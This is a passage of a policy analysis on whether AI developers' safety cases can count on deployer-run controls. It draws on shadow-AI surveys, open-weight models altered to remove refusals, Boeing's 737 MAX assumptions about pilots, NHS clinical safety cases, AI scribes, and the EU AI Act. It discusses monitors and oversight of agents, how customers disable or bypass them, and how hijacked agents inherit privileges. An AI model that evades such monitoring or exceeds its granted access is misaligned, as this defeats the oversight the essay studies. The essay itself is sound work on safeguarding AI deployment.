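Official bodies have not supplied a better number. When the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about shadow AI in September 2026, it relied on Microsoft's figure of 71 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. A government agency's use of the figure makes it sound more authoritative but is not further evidence for it.

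Between a quarter and a half of office workers in rich countries have probably used AI that their employer had not approved, and the figure could be higher. Hardly any of the surveys separately sampled people who work in shops, warehouses or care homes, so they provide little evidence about these workers.

### How 45 per cent became shadow AI

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. It defined regular use as at least once every 15 days and counted use that was "authorized or not". The figure has been widely repeated, but it is wrong as a measure of unsanctioned use because it includes employees who used only their company's licensed assistant.

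The confusion began with Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). The summary at the top said that employees' use of unapproved shadow AI had "tripled to 45%", but further down, the release correctly described the figure as frequent use of AI tools. Verdict then reported that the share of employees using shadow AI had risen from 15 to 45 per cent.

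One website that had repeated the error later withdrew it, in *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned*, and used BlackFog's figure instead. The website explained the difference well, but wrongly added that no source had ever made the claim about approval, which had appeared in Verizon's own press release.

The mistake can make a fall in unsanctioned use look like a rise. When an employer buys all its staff licences for an approved assistant, Verizon's measure of regular use goes up, but unsanctioned use probably goes down because people have less need of their own tools. In Microsoft's survey, 28 per cent of employees said their company offered no approved option.

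BlackFog's results were also misreported. Of the 49 per cent who used unsanctioned tools, 58 per cent relied on free versions, which is about 28 per cent of everyone surveyed. TechRadar's *Is 'Shadow AI' a threat to your business?* presented 58 per cent as the share of all employees who used unapproved or free tools.

Verizon's other figures deserve more attention than they got, because they come from software on company devices rather than self-reports. Sixty-seven per cent of AI users reached AI services through personal accounts, down from 72 per cent the year before. If that share also holds for regular users, about 30 per cent of employees regularly use AI at work through an account the employer doesn't manage, though some of them may have permission. At the average company, more than 15 per cent of users had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers, and such extensions often collect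 whatever the user is looking at.

Verizon also examined data-loss prevention systems, which flag sensitive material leaving a company. Shadow AI had become the third most common type of non-malicious insider action that these systems detected, and employees sent source code more often than any other material. Employers had not approved this use, but it was monitored, since their own software had recorded it.

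### Counting tools instead of people

Security companies can also count the AI tools connected to their customers' systems. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of the tools observed by the security company Reco had no IT oversight, and that small businesses averaged 414 unsanctioned tools per 1,000 employees. At that rate, a firm with 50 staff would have about 21.

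Counting tools gives a tool with one user the same weight as a tool with a thousand. In a company with one approved assistant used by 900 people and four unapproved tools used by five people each, 80 per cent of the AI tools are unsanctioned, but only about 2 per cent of the AI users use them.

Other companies measure the amount of use. Akamai reports that nearly half of corporate AI use bypasses company security, and *49% of Employees Use AI Tools Their Employer Has Not Sanctioned* cites Harmonic Security data indicating that close to three quarters of corporate ChatGPT use is on personal accounts. Akamai also identifies a group of highly active users. If a small group generates much of the traffic, its behavior largely determines a measure of use but barely affects a survey of employees.

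### Pasted text and connected agents

All these measures group very different activities together. An employee who pastes a letter into a chatbot exposes that letter, but the chatbot can't retrieve the others. The harm can still be serious, because the letter may contain private information. PagerDuty's survey found that 34 per cent of office staff had entered customer data into public AI tools.

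An agent with an employee's login can change records and send messages, and it can continue after the employee has gone home. The NCSC warned that an attacker who takes over such an agent gains the agent's data and privileges. Adebayo describes how easily employees can grant this access. An employee adds a meeting assistant and clicks "Allow" when prompted for permission to read files and calendars. This involves no software purchase, so nobody carries out a security review.

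In the most relevant survey result, from BlackFog, 51 per cent of employees said they had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval. Only 49 per cent used unsanctioned tools at all, so at least a few people must have connected approved tools in unapproved ways. A company can therefore approve an assistant and still not know which systems it can reach. But "connected" could mean anything from a calendar reminder to an agent with access to the payment system.

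Connections can also remain after the people who made them have left the company, and Adebayo warns that agents can too. This is plausible because companies often fail to withdraw even employees' own access. In 1Password's survey, 38 per cent of employees had got into a former employer's accounts, data or applications after leaving.

Some deployer-run controls still work on an agent the deployer doesn't know about. If the insurer's payment system caps each employee's payments at $20,000 a day, the cap also applies to any agent using that employee's login, as does a rule that adjusters cannot open payroll records. Human review and monitoring usually have to be set up for a particular agent, but account limits apply to anyone or anything using the account. An insurer worried about shadow AI may do better to reduce its employees' access than to search for every tool they have installed.

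Bans are less dependable. In PagerDuty's survey, 48 per cent of employees who had used AI outside company policy had faced formal consequences such as warnings, and 39 per cent of respondents said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than disclose it and risk a refusal. An adjuster who gets a warning for using a chatbot on an office laptop may photograph the document and use her phone instead. The insurer would have no record of this, so the ban would appear to have worked. The NCSC advises organisations to reduce shadow AI instead of trying to eliminate it, because they can't block every tool and need staff to be open about what they want to use.

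### Personal use and open weights

Outside the workplace, there is often nobody to approve AI use. People who use AI at home are their own deployers, so the term "unsanctioned" doesn't apply. The developer's filters still run, but every control that a deployer would run depends on one person, who may not know such controls exist.

Agents are riskier than chatbots in personal use for the same reason as at work. When someone installs an agent on a home computer and connects it to a developer's model, the developer can filter the exchanges and close the account, but it can't see what else is on the computer or decide which folders the agent may open. A company's security team might notice a strange program sending data out at night, but most households have no such team. Safe defaults therefore matter most in personal use, which is one argument for Anthropic's decision to make auto mode standard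 on individual plans first.

Running open-weight models on private machines is the clearest case of uncontrollable use. Many ordinary laptops can run the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and OpenAI can't remove it from any of them.

Nobody can count this use directly, and every available substitute is flawed. Download totals can be far too high, because one company may download a model thousands of times if its servers fetch a fresh copy whenever they start. They can also be too low, because one download can serve any number of people and users can share copies. Observers also can't learn from download totals what anyone did with the model.

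Researchers can also scan the internet for machines that run models and accept requests from anyone. These scans miss models on private laptops and behind company firewalls, so they can't show how many machines run models or what share of owners are careless. Each machine found is still a problem, because anyone on the internet can use the model at the owner's expense, and the owner and the developer may not know who is using it.

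The third substitute is the number of versions in public collections that someone has altered to remove the model's trained refusals. This number doesn't measure how many people use those versions, and many may have hardly any users, but one popular version is enough to matter. Removing the refusals takes some skill, but downloading the result takes very little, so a developer can't assume that only experts will have an unrestricted copy.

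Private use is probably small compared with the use of hosted models, and it generally involves less capable models, since Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest ones on their own servers or those of cloud companies. But it could account for a much larger share of deliberate misuse than of all use, because someone planning a crime has a reason to avoid a service that keeps records, although 793 people used Claude anyway.

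### Is uncontrolled use the norm?

The claim that uncontrolled use is the norm could refer to most people, most tasks or most of the potential harm. The table uses an invented company to show how much the three can differ. Its last column multiplies the number of tasks by a rough weight for the damage one task could do: 1 for the approved chatbot, 2 for a personal account and 100 for an agent with credentials.

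| Kind of use | People | Tasks a week | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved chatbot | 600 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Approved claims agent | 10 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Chatbots on personal accounts | 300 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Self-installed agents with staff logins | 10 | 2,000 | 200,000 |

Unsanctioned use accounts for 34 per cent of the people, 25 per cent of the tasks and 40 per cent of the potential harm. If the company had no claims agent, unsanctioned use would account for 94 per cent of the potential harm, with no change in employees' behaviour. The weights are guesses, but the result doesn't depend much on their exact values. A few agents account for most of the potential harm from both sanctioned and unsanctioned use, and ten people are responsible for 97 per cent of the unsanctioned part. A survey would find the 310 people using unapproved AI, but it wouldn't show which ten are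 responsible for most of that harm.

The evidence shows that unsanctioned use is common among workers, but not that most of them engage in it. It may account for most AI tasks at some companies, if Harmonic's data on ChatGPT are typical. Nobody has published a measure of unsanctioned use weighted by potential harm, which is what a safety case needs.

None of these figures measures strictly uncontrolled use. Most of the tools in the surveys run on a developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests and close accounts. Most AI use would be beyond anyone's control only if open-weight models on private machines were used more than models on developers' servers, and no measurement comes close to showing that.

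The claim is much stronger if "uncontrolled" means that the deployer has no effective control. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers and Veeam's survey of companies both suggest that approved use often lacks such control too. An approved agent that nobody watches may be no safer than an unapproved one, and the approval may lead people to give it more access. Uncontrolled use in this sense could well be the norm, but shadow AI would be only part of the reason.

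Unsanctioned use limits how much a deployer's controls can cover. In the invented company, controls that managers set up for each approved agent can't cover more than 60 per cent of use, weighted by danger, however conscientious the managers are. At that level of coverage, the invented coding agent would far exceed its developer's limit on serious incidents. A developer that surveyed only the managers would hear only about approved use, and might reasonably conclude that its customers were careful.

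## What other industries and the law require when safety depends on the user

Makers of factory machines, cars and aircraft also sell to people whose conduct they can't see. Their industries have worked out how much care a maker may assume from users, and what it must do first. Lawmakers have instead made care a legal duty of the deployer in health care and, more recently, in AI.

### Foreseeable misuse and the order of safeguards

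The designer of a factory press can predict that a worker will reach inside to free a jammed part without switching the press off. Safety engineers call this reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. ISO 12100, the international standard for machine safety, requires designers to allow for it when they assess risk. The standard's examples include losing concentration, taking the easiest way to do a job, and being under pressure to keep the machine running.

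Much of the carelessness that researchers have found among users of AI agents fits this definition. Developers don't intend people to approve commands unread or to give an agent a senior employee's login, but both are easy to foresee. Under the machinery rules, a developer would have to include the resulting harm in its risk estimate instead of treating it as the customer's fault.

ISO 12100 also puts safeguards in a fixed order of preference:

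1. Design the hazard out. The press maker narrows the opening so that a hand doesn't fit. The insurer gives its claims agent no login for the payroll system.
2. Guard against the hazards that remain. The press stops when someone lifts its cover. The payment system refuses to pay out more than $20,000 a day.
3. Inform the user about the remaining risk. The press comes with a manual and warning labels. The insurer tells its clerk to read every claim before approving it.

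A designer may not skip to the third step to save money. A narrow opening protects everyone without further effort, whereas a warning works only if every worker heeds it every day. The standard treats the factory owner's supervision and training as additions to the designer's measures, not replacements for them.

Designers also have to consider whether people will want to defeat a guard, for instance because it slows them down. Claude Code's auto mode interrupts users less than permission prompts do, so they have less reason to switch it off.

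The order still allows makers to rely on users. A chainsaw with no exposed chain would be useless, so its maker has to trust the user to some extent. But the maker first has to fit a chain brake and a hand guard, and can rely on the user's care only for the risk that remains.

### Parts made for an unknown car

Chip makers often develop a part without knowing which car it will go into. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The chip maker writes down its assumptions about the car, such as that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it freezes. It then designs and tests the chip on that basis and gives the list to the buyer.

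The carmaker has to check each assumption against the car's actual design. If the car has no circuit to restart the chip, the carmaker can add one, have the chip changed, or show that the difference doesn't matter. The supplier may assume almost anything, provided it states the assumption and somebody competent checks it.

A general-purpose AI model is like such a part because its developer doesn't know what customers will build around it. Anthropic's risk reports contain something like the supplier's list, but the second half of the procedure is usually missing: no identified buyer checks the list and takes responsibility for the result. RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker in Barrett and colleagues' exercise, tried to take the buyer's role but lacked the evidence to do so.

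### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing assumed too much of pilots when it assessed the safety of the 737 MAX, even though airlines are about the most careful deployers a manufacturer could have. Their pilots hold licences, train in simulators and memorise emergency procedures.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. A high reading from a single angle sensor was enough to activate MCAS, so a faulty sensor could cause it to push the nose down during a normal climb.

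After two crashes, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had assessed the hazard of unintended MCAS activation. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four grades of severity. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately, and follow their memorised procedures. Pilots had to act within seconds, because MCAS could move the stabiliser for about ten seconds at a time and start again five seconds after the pilot's last correction.

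Boeing tested these assumptions by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the controls getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing didn't simulate the sensor fault that would cause this movement. In a real aircraft, the fault also made the captain's control column shake, which is a stall warning, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

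A faulty reading triggered MCAS on three flights. On the first, a Lion Air crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, cut the power to the stabiliser motor, flew on by hand and landed safely. On the same aircraft's next flight, in October 2018, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements over six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people on board died.

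In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew did cut the power to the motor, as the emergency procedure required. By then the aircraft was badly out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. The flight data suggest they restored the power about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

According to the NTSB, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. The agency mainly criticized Boeing for not adequately considering how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots, and it did not conclude that the crews were incompetent. It cited the general view among experts that an aircraft's design should limit the consequences of human error. Its findings were preliminary, and other countries were leading the accident investigations.

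Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, not just the MAX, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed it to. The FAA and the industry had known since 2002 that they had no method for estimating how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that Boeing also had its own evidence against the assumptions. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the outcome as catastrophic.

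The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the hazard, taking every alert into account, and change the design, procedures or training wherever pilots might not act as assumed. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for checking such assumptions and to require manufacturers to use them.

AI developers could make both of Boeing's mistakes. First, Boeing tested pilots' responses in unrealistically simple conditions. A reviewer who catches a dangerous command on an otherwise quiet screen may miss it after a hundred harmless ones. Anthropic's paid testers missed dangerous commands more often when they followed many harmless ones. Second, Boeing let its assumption about pilots determine how safe the design had to be. Its confidence in them lowered the severity rating, which set the engineering requirements for MCAS, so the pilots got less protection. A developer that expects customers to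 supervise its agent may likewise build fewer safeguards into the agent.

### Two safety cases for every hospital system

In England's National Health Service (NHS), the manufacturer and the deployer each have to write a safety case. Under DCB0129, a manufacturer of health software must identify the clinical risks of its product and show how it has reduced them. It can reuse this safety case for every customer. Under DCB0160, each organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital trust, must identify the clinical risks in its own setting and show how it has reduced them. Both standards have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012.

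This arrangement addresses the problem that Habli and colleagues raised about AI, since the party that knows the facts about the setting has to make the argument about it. On paper, the manufacturer needn't assume that hospitals are careful, because each hospital must show that it is.

*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, examines how often both safety cases exist. In early 2025 the researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, and 204 replied. These organisations reported a total of 14,747 deployments of digital technology, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. The last column of the table shows what the shares would be if having one safety case made having the other neither more nor less likely.

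| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments | Share if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% | 5.7% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 20.3% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% | 16.2% |
| Neither | 70.1% | 57.8% |

(The reported shares come from slightly different sets of organisations, so they add up to a little over 100 per cent.)

The manufacturer's and the hospital's safety cases tend to be present or missing together, much as a careless deployer's controls might be. The hospital had its own safety case about two thirds of the time when the manufacturer's was on record, but only about 6 per cent of the time when it was not. A conscientious manufacturer therefore has some reason to expect more conscientious customers than average, perhaps because hospitals that ask suppliers for paperwork also do their own. Even so, about a third of those customers had no safety case to show.

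A missing document does not prove that nobody considered the risks. One organisation said it expected suppliers to meet DCB0129 but did not record whether they had. Organisations also disagreed about which systems counted, and their totals ranged from none to more than a thousand. Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust said about 135 of its systems would need documentation and 11 had both safety cases, but warned that the definition was not consistent.

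Many of the undocumented systems are also old, and a council of clinical safety officers has argued that software is probably less risky if it has run for years without trouble. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults in health software can go unnoticed for years. A coding error in one widely used risk calculator affected more than 260,000 people over seven years before anyone found it.

On the other hand, the figures may make hospitals look better than they are, because the researchers did not assess the quality of the documents. They say that some safety cases are barely altered templates or copies of another hospital's. Two of the four researchers sell clinical safety services, which gives them an interest in finding a shortage, but the NHS organisations supplied the numbers.

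The law gave hospitals a duty but little help in carrying it out. A trained clinician, called a clinical safety officer, must lead each assessment. In a follow-up published in August 2026, the same researchers reported that NHS organisations had on average the equivalent of one full-time officer, according to BMJ Group. The average organisation in the first study had 83 technologies. Many officers had other jobs, and in some places the officer was a senior executive with little time for the role. Nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance.

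Thirteen organisations reported both safety cases for everything they used, including one with 50 technologies, so it is possible to do this. But a manufacturer that assumed hospitals had written a safety case because the law required it would have been wrong about 78 per cent of the time.

### Note-taking tools that outran approval

AI scribes are a newer test case for the same rules. A scribe transcribes a consultation and drafts the clinical note or a letter to the patient. Clinicians like them because they save time. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) cites a study of nine London services in which appointments became shorter and doctors interacted more with patients.

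Many NHS staff started using AI scribes before anyone had checked them. On 9 June 2025, NHS England's chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, wrote that several scribes that did not meet NHS standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice" (Healthcare Management, *Doctors ‘using unapproved AI software’ to record appointments, investigation reveals*). NHS England warned that liability for such tools would fall on the trust, the practice or the individual clinician (Patient Safety Learning, *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*, 2025).

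The British Medical Association told GPs to pause use of AI scribes unless they had carried out safety and data protection checks, even if the scribe came bundled with other software. In Digital Health News' *BMA warns GPs on the ‘substantial’ risks of AI scribing tools* (2025), Wes Streeting, then health secretary, says he had heard of clinicians using scribes before their practice or trust had caught up. He did not encourage this, but took it as a sign that clinicians were "crying out for" AI.

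Some organisations had therefore adopted products that did not meet national standards, and some clinicians were apparently using products that their organisations had not adopted. A better safety case from the manufacturer would have helped only with the first problem. Ignorance also contributed. Grimes and Oskrochi (2025) write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that the letter revealed how many clinicians did not know their legal obligations. These clinicians were trained professionals in a regulated industry, and a national body was writing to warn them.

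NHS England then made compliant products easier to find by publishing a list of 19 suppliers in January 2026, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026). The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that they have completed the paperwork. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations to write their own DCB0160 safety case and to check that the supplier has met DCB0129. It also warns that some staff may use scribes without the organisation's supervision, which is effectively foreseeable misuse. It requires suppliers to build in safeguards against uses beyond the product's purpose, but these don't help when a doctor has chosen a different supplier.

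The rules on the products have since loosened for some scribes. In June 2025, NHS England required any scribe that summarised consultations to have at least the lowest class of medical device registration, according to SSLMCs, a GP committee. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter of 29 July, announced new guidance from the medicines regulator, the MHRA. Under it, some scribes that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes "for review by a clinician" are not medical devices. The letter adds that users remain responsible for checking the output.

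The exemption makes sense if clinicians correct mistakes before anyone relies on them. But it moves the main safeguard from the first steps of the machine-safety order to the last. A month later, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported mistakes that clinicians had not caught. One scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found. Another recorded a doctor advising a patient to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned.

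Patients found several of these mistakes themselves. Healthwatch England collected only 44 stories, from people who chose to respond, and says it is unclear whether scribes make more mistakes than clinicians do in their own notes. The stories also don't show whether the scribes were approved. Still, they show that clinicians can miss mistakes when they review a fluent, plausible draft, as research on automation bias would predict.

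### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act goes further than most laws in setting duties for deployers. It defines a deployer as any person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Most of the duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or run critical infrastructure.

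Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system appears to pose a serious risk, they must stop using it and alert the provider. Providers, who are usually the developers, must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also try to design out or control a risk before leaving deployers to deal with it through information and training, an order of safeguards much like that of ISO 12100.

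If deployers complied, a developer could assume much of the oversight it now only hopes for. But these duties don't apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that they were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them less than a week before that date. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates and says the delay allows time for technical standards on how to comply. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the delay does not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes.

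| Duty on deployers | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Avoid prohibited uses | 2 February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 |
| Support AI literacy among staff | 2 February 2025 |
| Disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Oversee, monitor and log standalone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversee, monitor and log high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

For now, a developer can rely on the Act only for the first three rows, and none of them requires anyone to watch an agent. Staff training may help, but the participants in many of the studies of careless approval were professional programmers, who presumably knew more about AI than most.

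Even after 2027, the oversight duties will not apply to many of the deployers who matter to a safety case. The only insurance uses on the high-risk list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so an agent that settles small car-damage claims would probably fall outside it. An ordinary coding agent probably would too, even though it can delete a live database. Someone who connects an agent to a personal email account is not legally a deployer.

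American frontier AI laws leave an even larger gap because they mainly bind large developers. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. All three require these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's also requires developers to publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, but it doesn't require customers to follow them.

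### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, places requirements on deployers. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias each year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

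In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 of the employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The researchers caution that a missing notice does not prove a breach. The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer decides whether it does. An employer without a notice may use no such tool, may use one that it believes to be exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers call the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

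In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches.

Given this, a developer of hiring software could not safely assume that its customers audited the software, and it could not use public records to find out which of them did. The second problem may be more serious for a safety case, because a developer can correct for neglect only if it knows the rate.

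### Whether a legal duty justifies assuming care

Developers have a reasonable argument for relying on the law. Every industry depends on other people obeying rules, and carmakers don't design brakes as if every driver were drunk. Laws also change behaviour, as seat belt laws did. Under the EU Act, deployers who neglect their oversight duties will face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and it would be odd for a developer to ignore duties that carry such fines.

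The argument is strongest when somebody checks that users comply. Airlines follow training rules partly because inspectors can ground them. The NHS standards had legal force for more than a decade, but without routine inspection, most hospitals could not produce the required documents. New York City had an enforcement agency, but it did not search thoroughly for violations. In both places, the law imposed a duty but produced little evidence that people were fulfilling it.

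A deployer can also comply with the rules without providing the control that a developer needs. A hospital could satisfy DCB0160 with a copied template, and an employer could post an audit without reading it. The EU's oversight rule covers more of what makes human review effective, since it requires reviewers to have competence and authority, but it does not limit how many decisions one person may oversee in a day.

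A manufacturer may be legally entitled to rely on a hospital to produce its own safety case, but that doesn't mean the hospital will do so. If the hospital skips it and a patient is harmed, a court may well hold the hospital responsible. That affects the manufacturer's liability, but it doesn't reduce the harm. A safety case has to estimate what will happen, so the manufacturer should treat the law as one reason to expect care and weigh it with whatever is known about compliance.

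In October 2026 the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in health care, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). HTN reports that the commission wants clear responsibilities throughout a product's life and a toolkit to help health organisations prepare for AI. The toolkit may matter more, since hospitals already had responsibilities.

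### Where the comparisons break down

A designer can list the ways people might misuse a press because it has an intended use, but no such list could cover everything people might try with a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use. If enough people have access to the model, almost any use is foreseeable.

Developers can still predict how people will misuse the controls, because the same mistakes recur whatever the task. They can allow for these mistakes without knowing whether the agent will handle insurance claims or software.

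AI deployers may also lack the expertise that customers in other industries have. A carmaker employs engineers who can check a chip supplier's assumptions, and a hospital has at least a part-time safety officer. But anyone can deploy an AI agent, and an employee who clicks "Allow" on a meeting assistant may not realise that they have deployed one. Proposals to require safety cases from AI deployers must account for this. The NHS struggled to get safety cases even from a few hundred organisations that already knew what they were.

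Designing out the hazard is also often harder for AI. Nobody needs to put a hand in a press, so the maker loses little by narrowing the opening. But customers pay for an agent's ability to run commands and change records, and that same ability makes it dangerous. Developers of capable agents will probably have to rely more on guards, and perhaps on instructions, than press makers do.

Evidence about users also goes out of date much sooner for AI than for aircraft. Once Boeing had properly tested how pilots respond to a fault, the results could hold for as long as the cockpit and the training stayed the same. An AI developer may release a stronger model within months, and its customers' reviewing habits can change as quickly.

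AI developers have one advantage over the older industries. A press maker can't tell when a factory has removed a guard, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can often see that a customer has turned off a monitor that came with the agent, and can stop the agent until the customer turns the monitor back on. Developers of open-weight models don't have this advantage.

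## How safety cases should change

Even a developer that runs its model on its own servers has to decide how much to count on controls it can't see. The evidence on review, monitoring, access limits and unsanctioned use supports a rule for that decision, which follows from three premises:

1. A safety case should hold for the use that will foreseeably occur.
2. Much of that use lacks deployer-run controls.
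3. Developers usually can't verify whether deployers run them.

Developers should therefore take no credit for deployer-run controls without evidence.

Under this rule, deployers' controls count only to the extent that the developer can demonstrate their coverage. If audits show that a monitor operates in at least 40 per cent of dangerous use, the developer sets c, the coverage term in the formula for remaining harm, to 0.4, even if the true figure is probably 60 per cent. If it has no evidence, it sets c to zero.

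Even if all three premises hold, zero is almost certainly wrong, because some deployers are careful. A developer choosing between two designs should therefore use its best estimate. But a developer presenting a safety case is asking other people to accept a risk, and Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever makes the case. The developer can publish both numbers, provided that the top claim depends on the number the developer can support.

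### Whether safety belongs to the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model cannot be safe or unsafe in itself. Its main example is phishing. An email urging someone to click a link before a deadline is ordinary. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about general biology. A developer that had to prove its model harmless in every foreseeable use would have to make the model useless.

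This rules out a strict reading of the premise that a safety case should hold for foreseeable use. On a more modest reading, the developer only has to count foreseeable harm in its estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports that. They hold that nobody can ask a safety question without specifying a context. One common context is a customer with a hurried reviewer and no monitor. A developer that specifies a careful customer instead has not assessed safety in that context. Their later *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives an example from medicine, a sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic that did far worse in hospitals than in validation.

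Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse, and many deployer-run controls are meant to prevent accidents. An agent about to delete a database can often check whether the database is live, but it can't check what a stranger will do with an email. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, sensibly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help anyone choose between them.

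A developer can't describe every setting, but it can sort settings by a few features that affect the danger, such as whether the agent may change live systems. It can then make a separate claim for each group.

### Whether the worst risks are already well guarded

The surveys of careless use count people and companies, but a safety case should weight use by danger. Suppose that 1 per cent of deployments carry 90 per cent of the danger, and that a control covers 95 per cent of the danger in those deployments but only 40 per cent elsewhere. The control then covers 89.5 per cent of the total danger, although a survey that counted every deployment equally would put the figure at about 40 per cent. If the most serious risks lie in a few banks, laboratories and ministries with good security teams, widespread carelessness elsewhere may hardly matter.

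The idea that risk is concentrated has some support. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of their misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

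A well-resourced deployer won't necessarily use safeguards. A criminal group with its own computing cluster, for example, has no reason to run them. Ordinary users can also download versions that a skilled team has already altered, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

The evidence about legitimate deployers isn't reassuring either. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, and some of the most expert organisations in the field left a test environment open to the internet. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of US critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. None of this evidence measures coverage at the most dangerous sites, where it could be high.

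The objection that most of the danger sits with a few careful customers weakens the premise about missing controls, but it also makes the conclusion easier to follow. If a developer believes most of the danger sits with twenty such customers, it can ask those twenty for evidence, which is far easier than surveying a million.

### What a developer can verify

A developer can learn something about its customers from each of audits, technical attestation and contracts, so the premise about verification is usually, but not always, true.

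An audit can sample deployments instead of checking every customer. Suppose an auditor picks 59 deployments at random, with each one's chance of selection proportional to how dangerous it is, and finds the control working in all of them. The developer can then be 95 per cent confident that coverage, weighted by danger, is above 95 per cent. A random sample is hard to get because customers can refuse, and those who agree are probably more careful. The developer therefore has to count refusals as failures. If a fifth of the sample refuses, the audit can't show coverage much above 80 per cent.

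In technical attestation, the deployer's machine sends a cryptographically signed report of the software it is running, and the developer's server checks the report before the agent can work. This could prove that a monitor is switched on, but not that anyone reads its alerts. To test whether someone does, the developer could send a harmless test alert, like the command Anthropic planted for its paid testers, and time the response.

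Attestation is harder with open weights because no server stands between the user and the model. One proposal is to lock a model to certified hardware. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think this could help only in niche applications, since it requires specialised equipment that smaller organisations may be unable to afford. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes attested logs of training runs, which would record attempts to retrain a model. These logs would be more useful to investigators than to a developer trying to estimate how its model is used.

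A contract gives the developer a right to audit a customer and a reason to cut them off if they break its terms. Companies that had accepted Anthropic's terms still extracted Claude's answers, which suggests that a contract is weak evidence of what a customer does. The contract becomes useful when the developer audits the customer.

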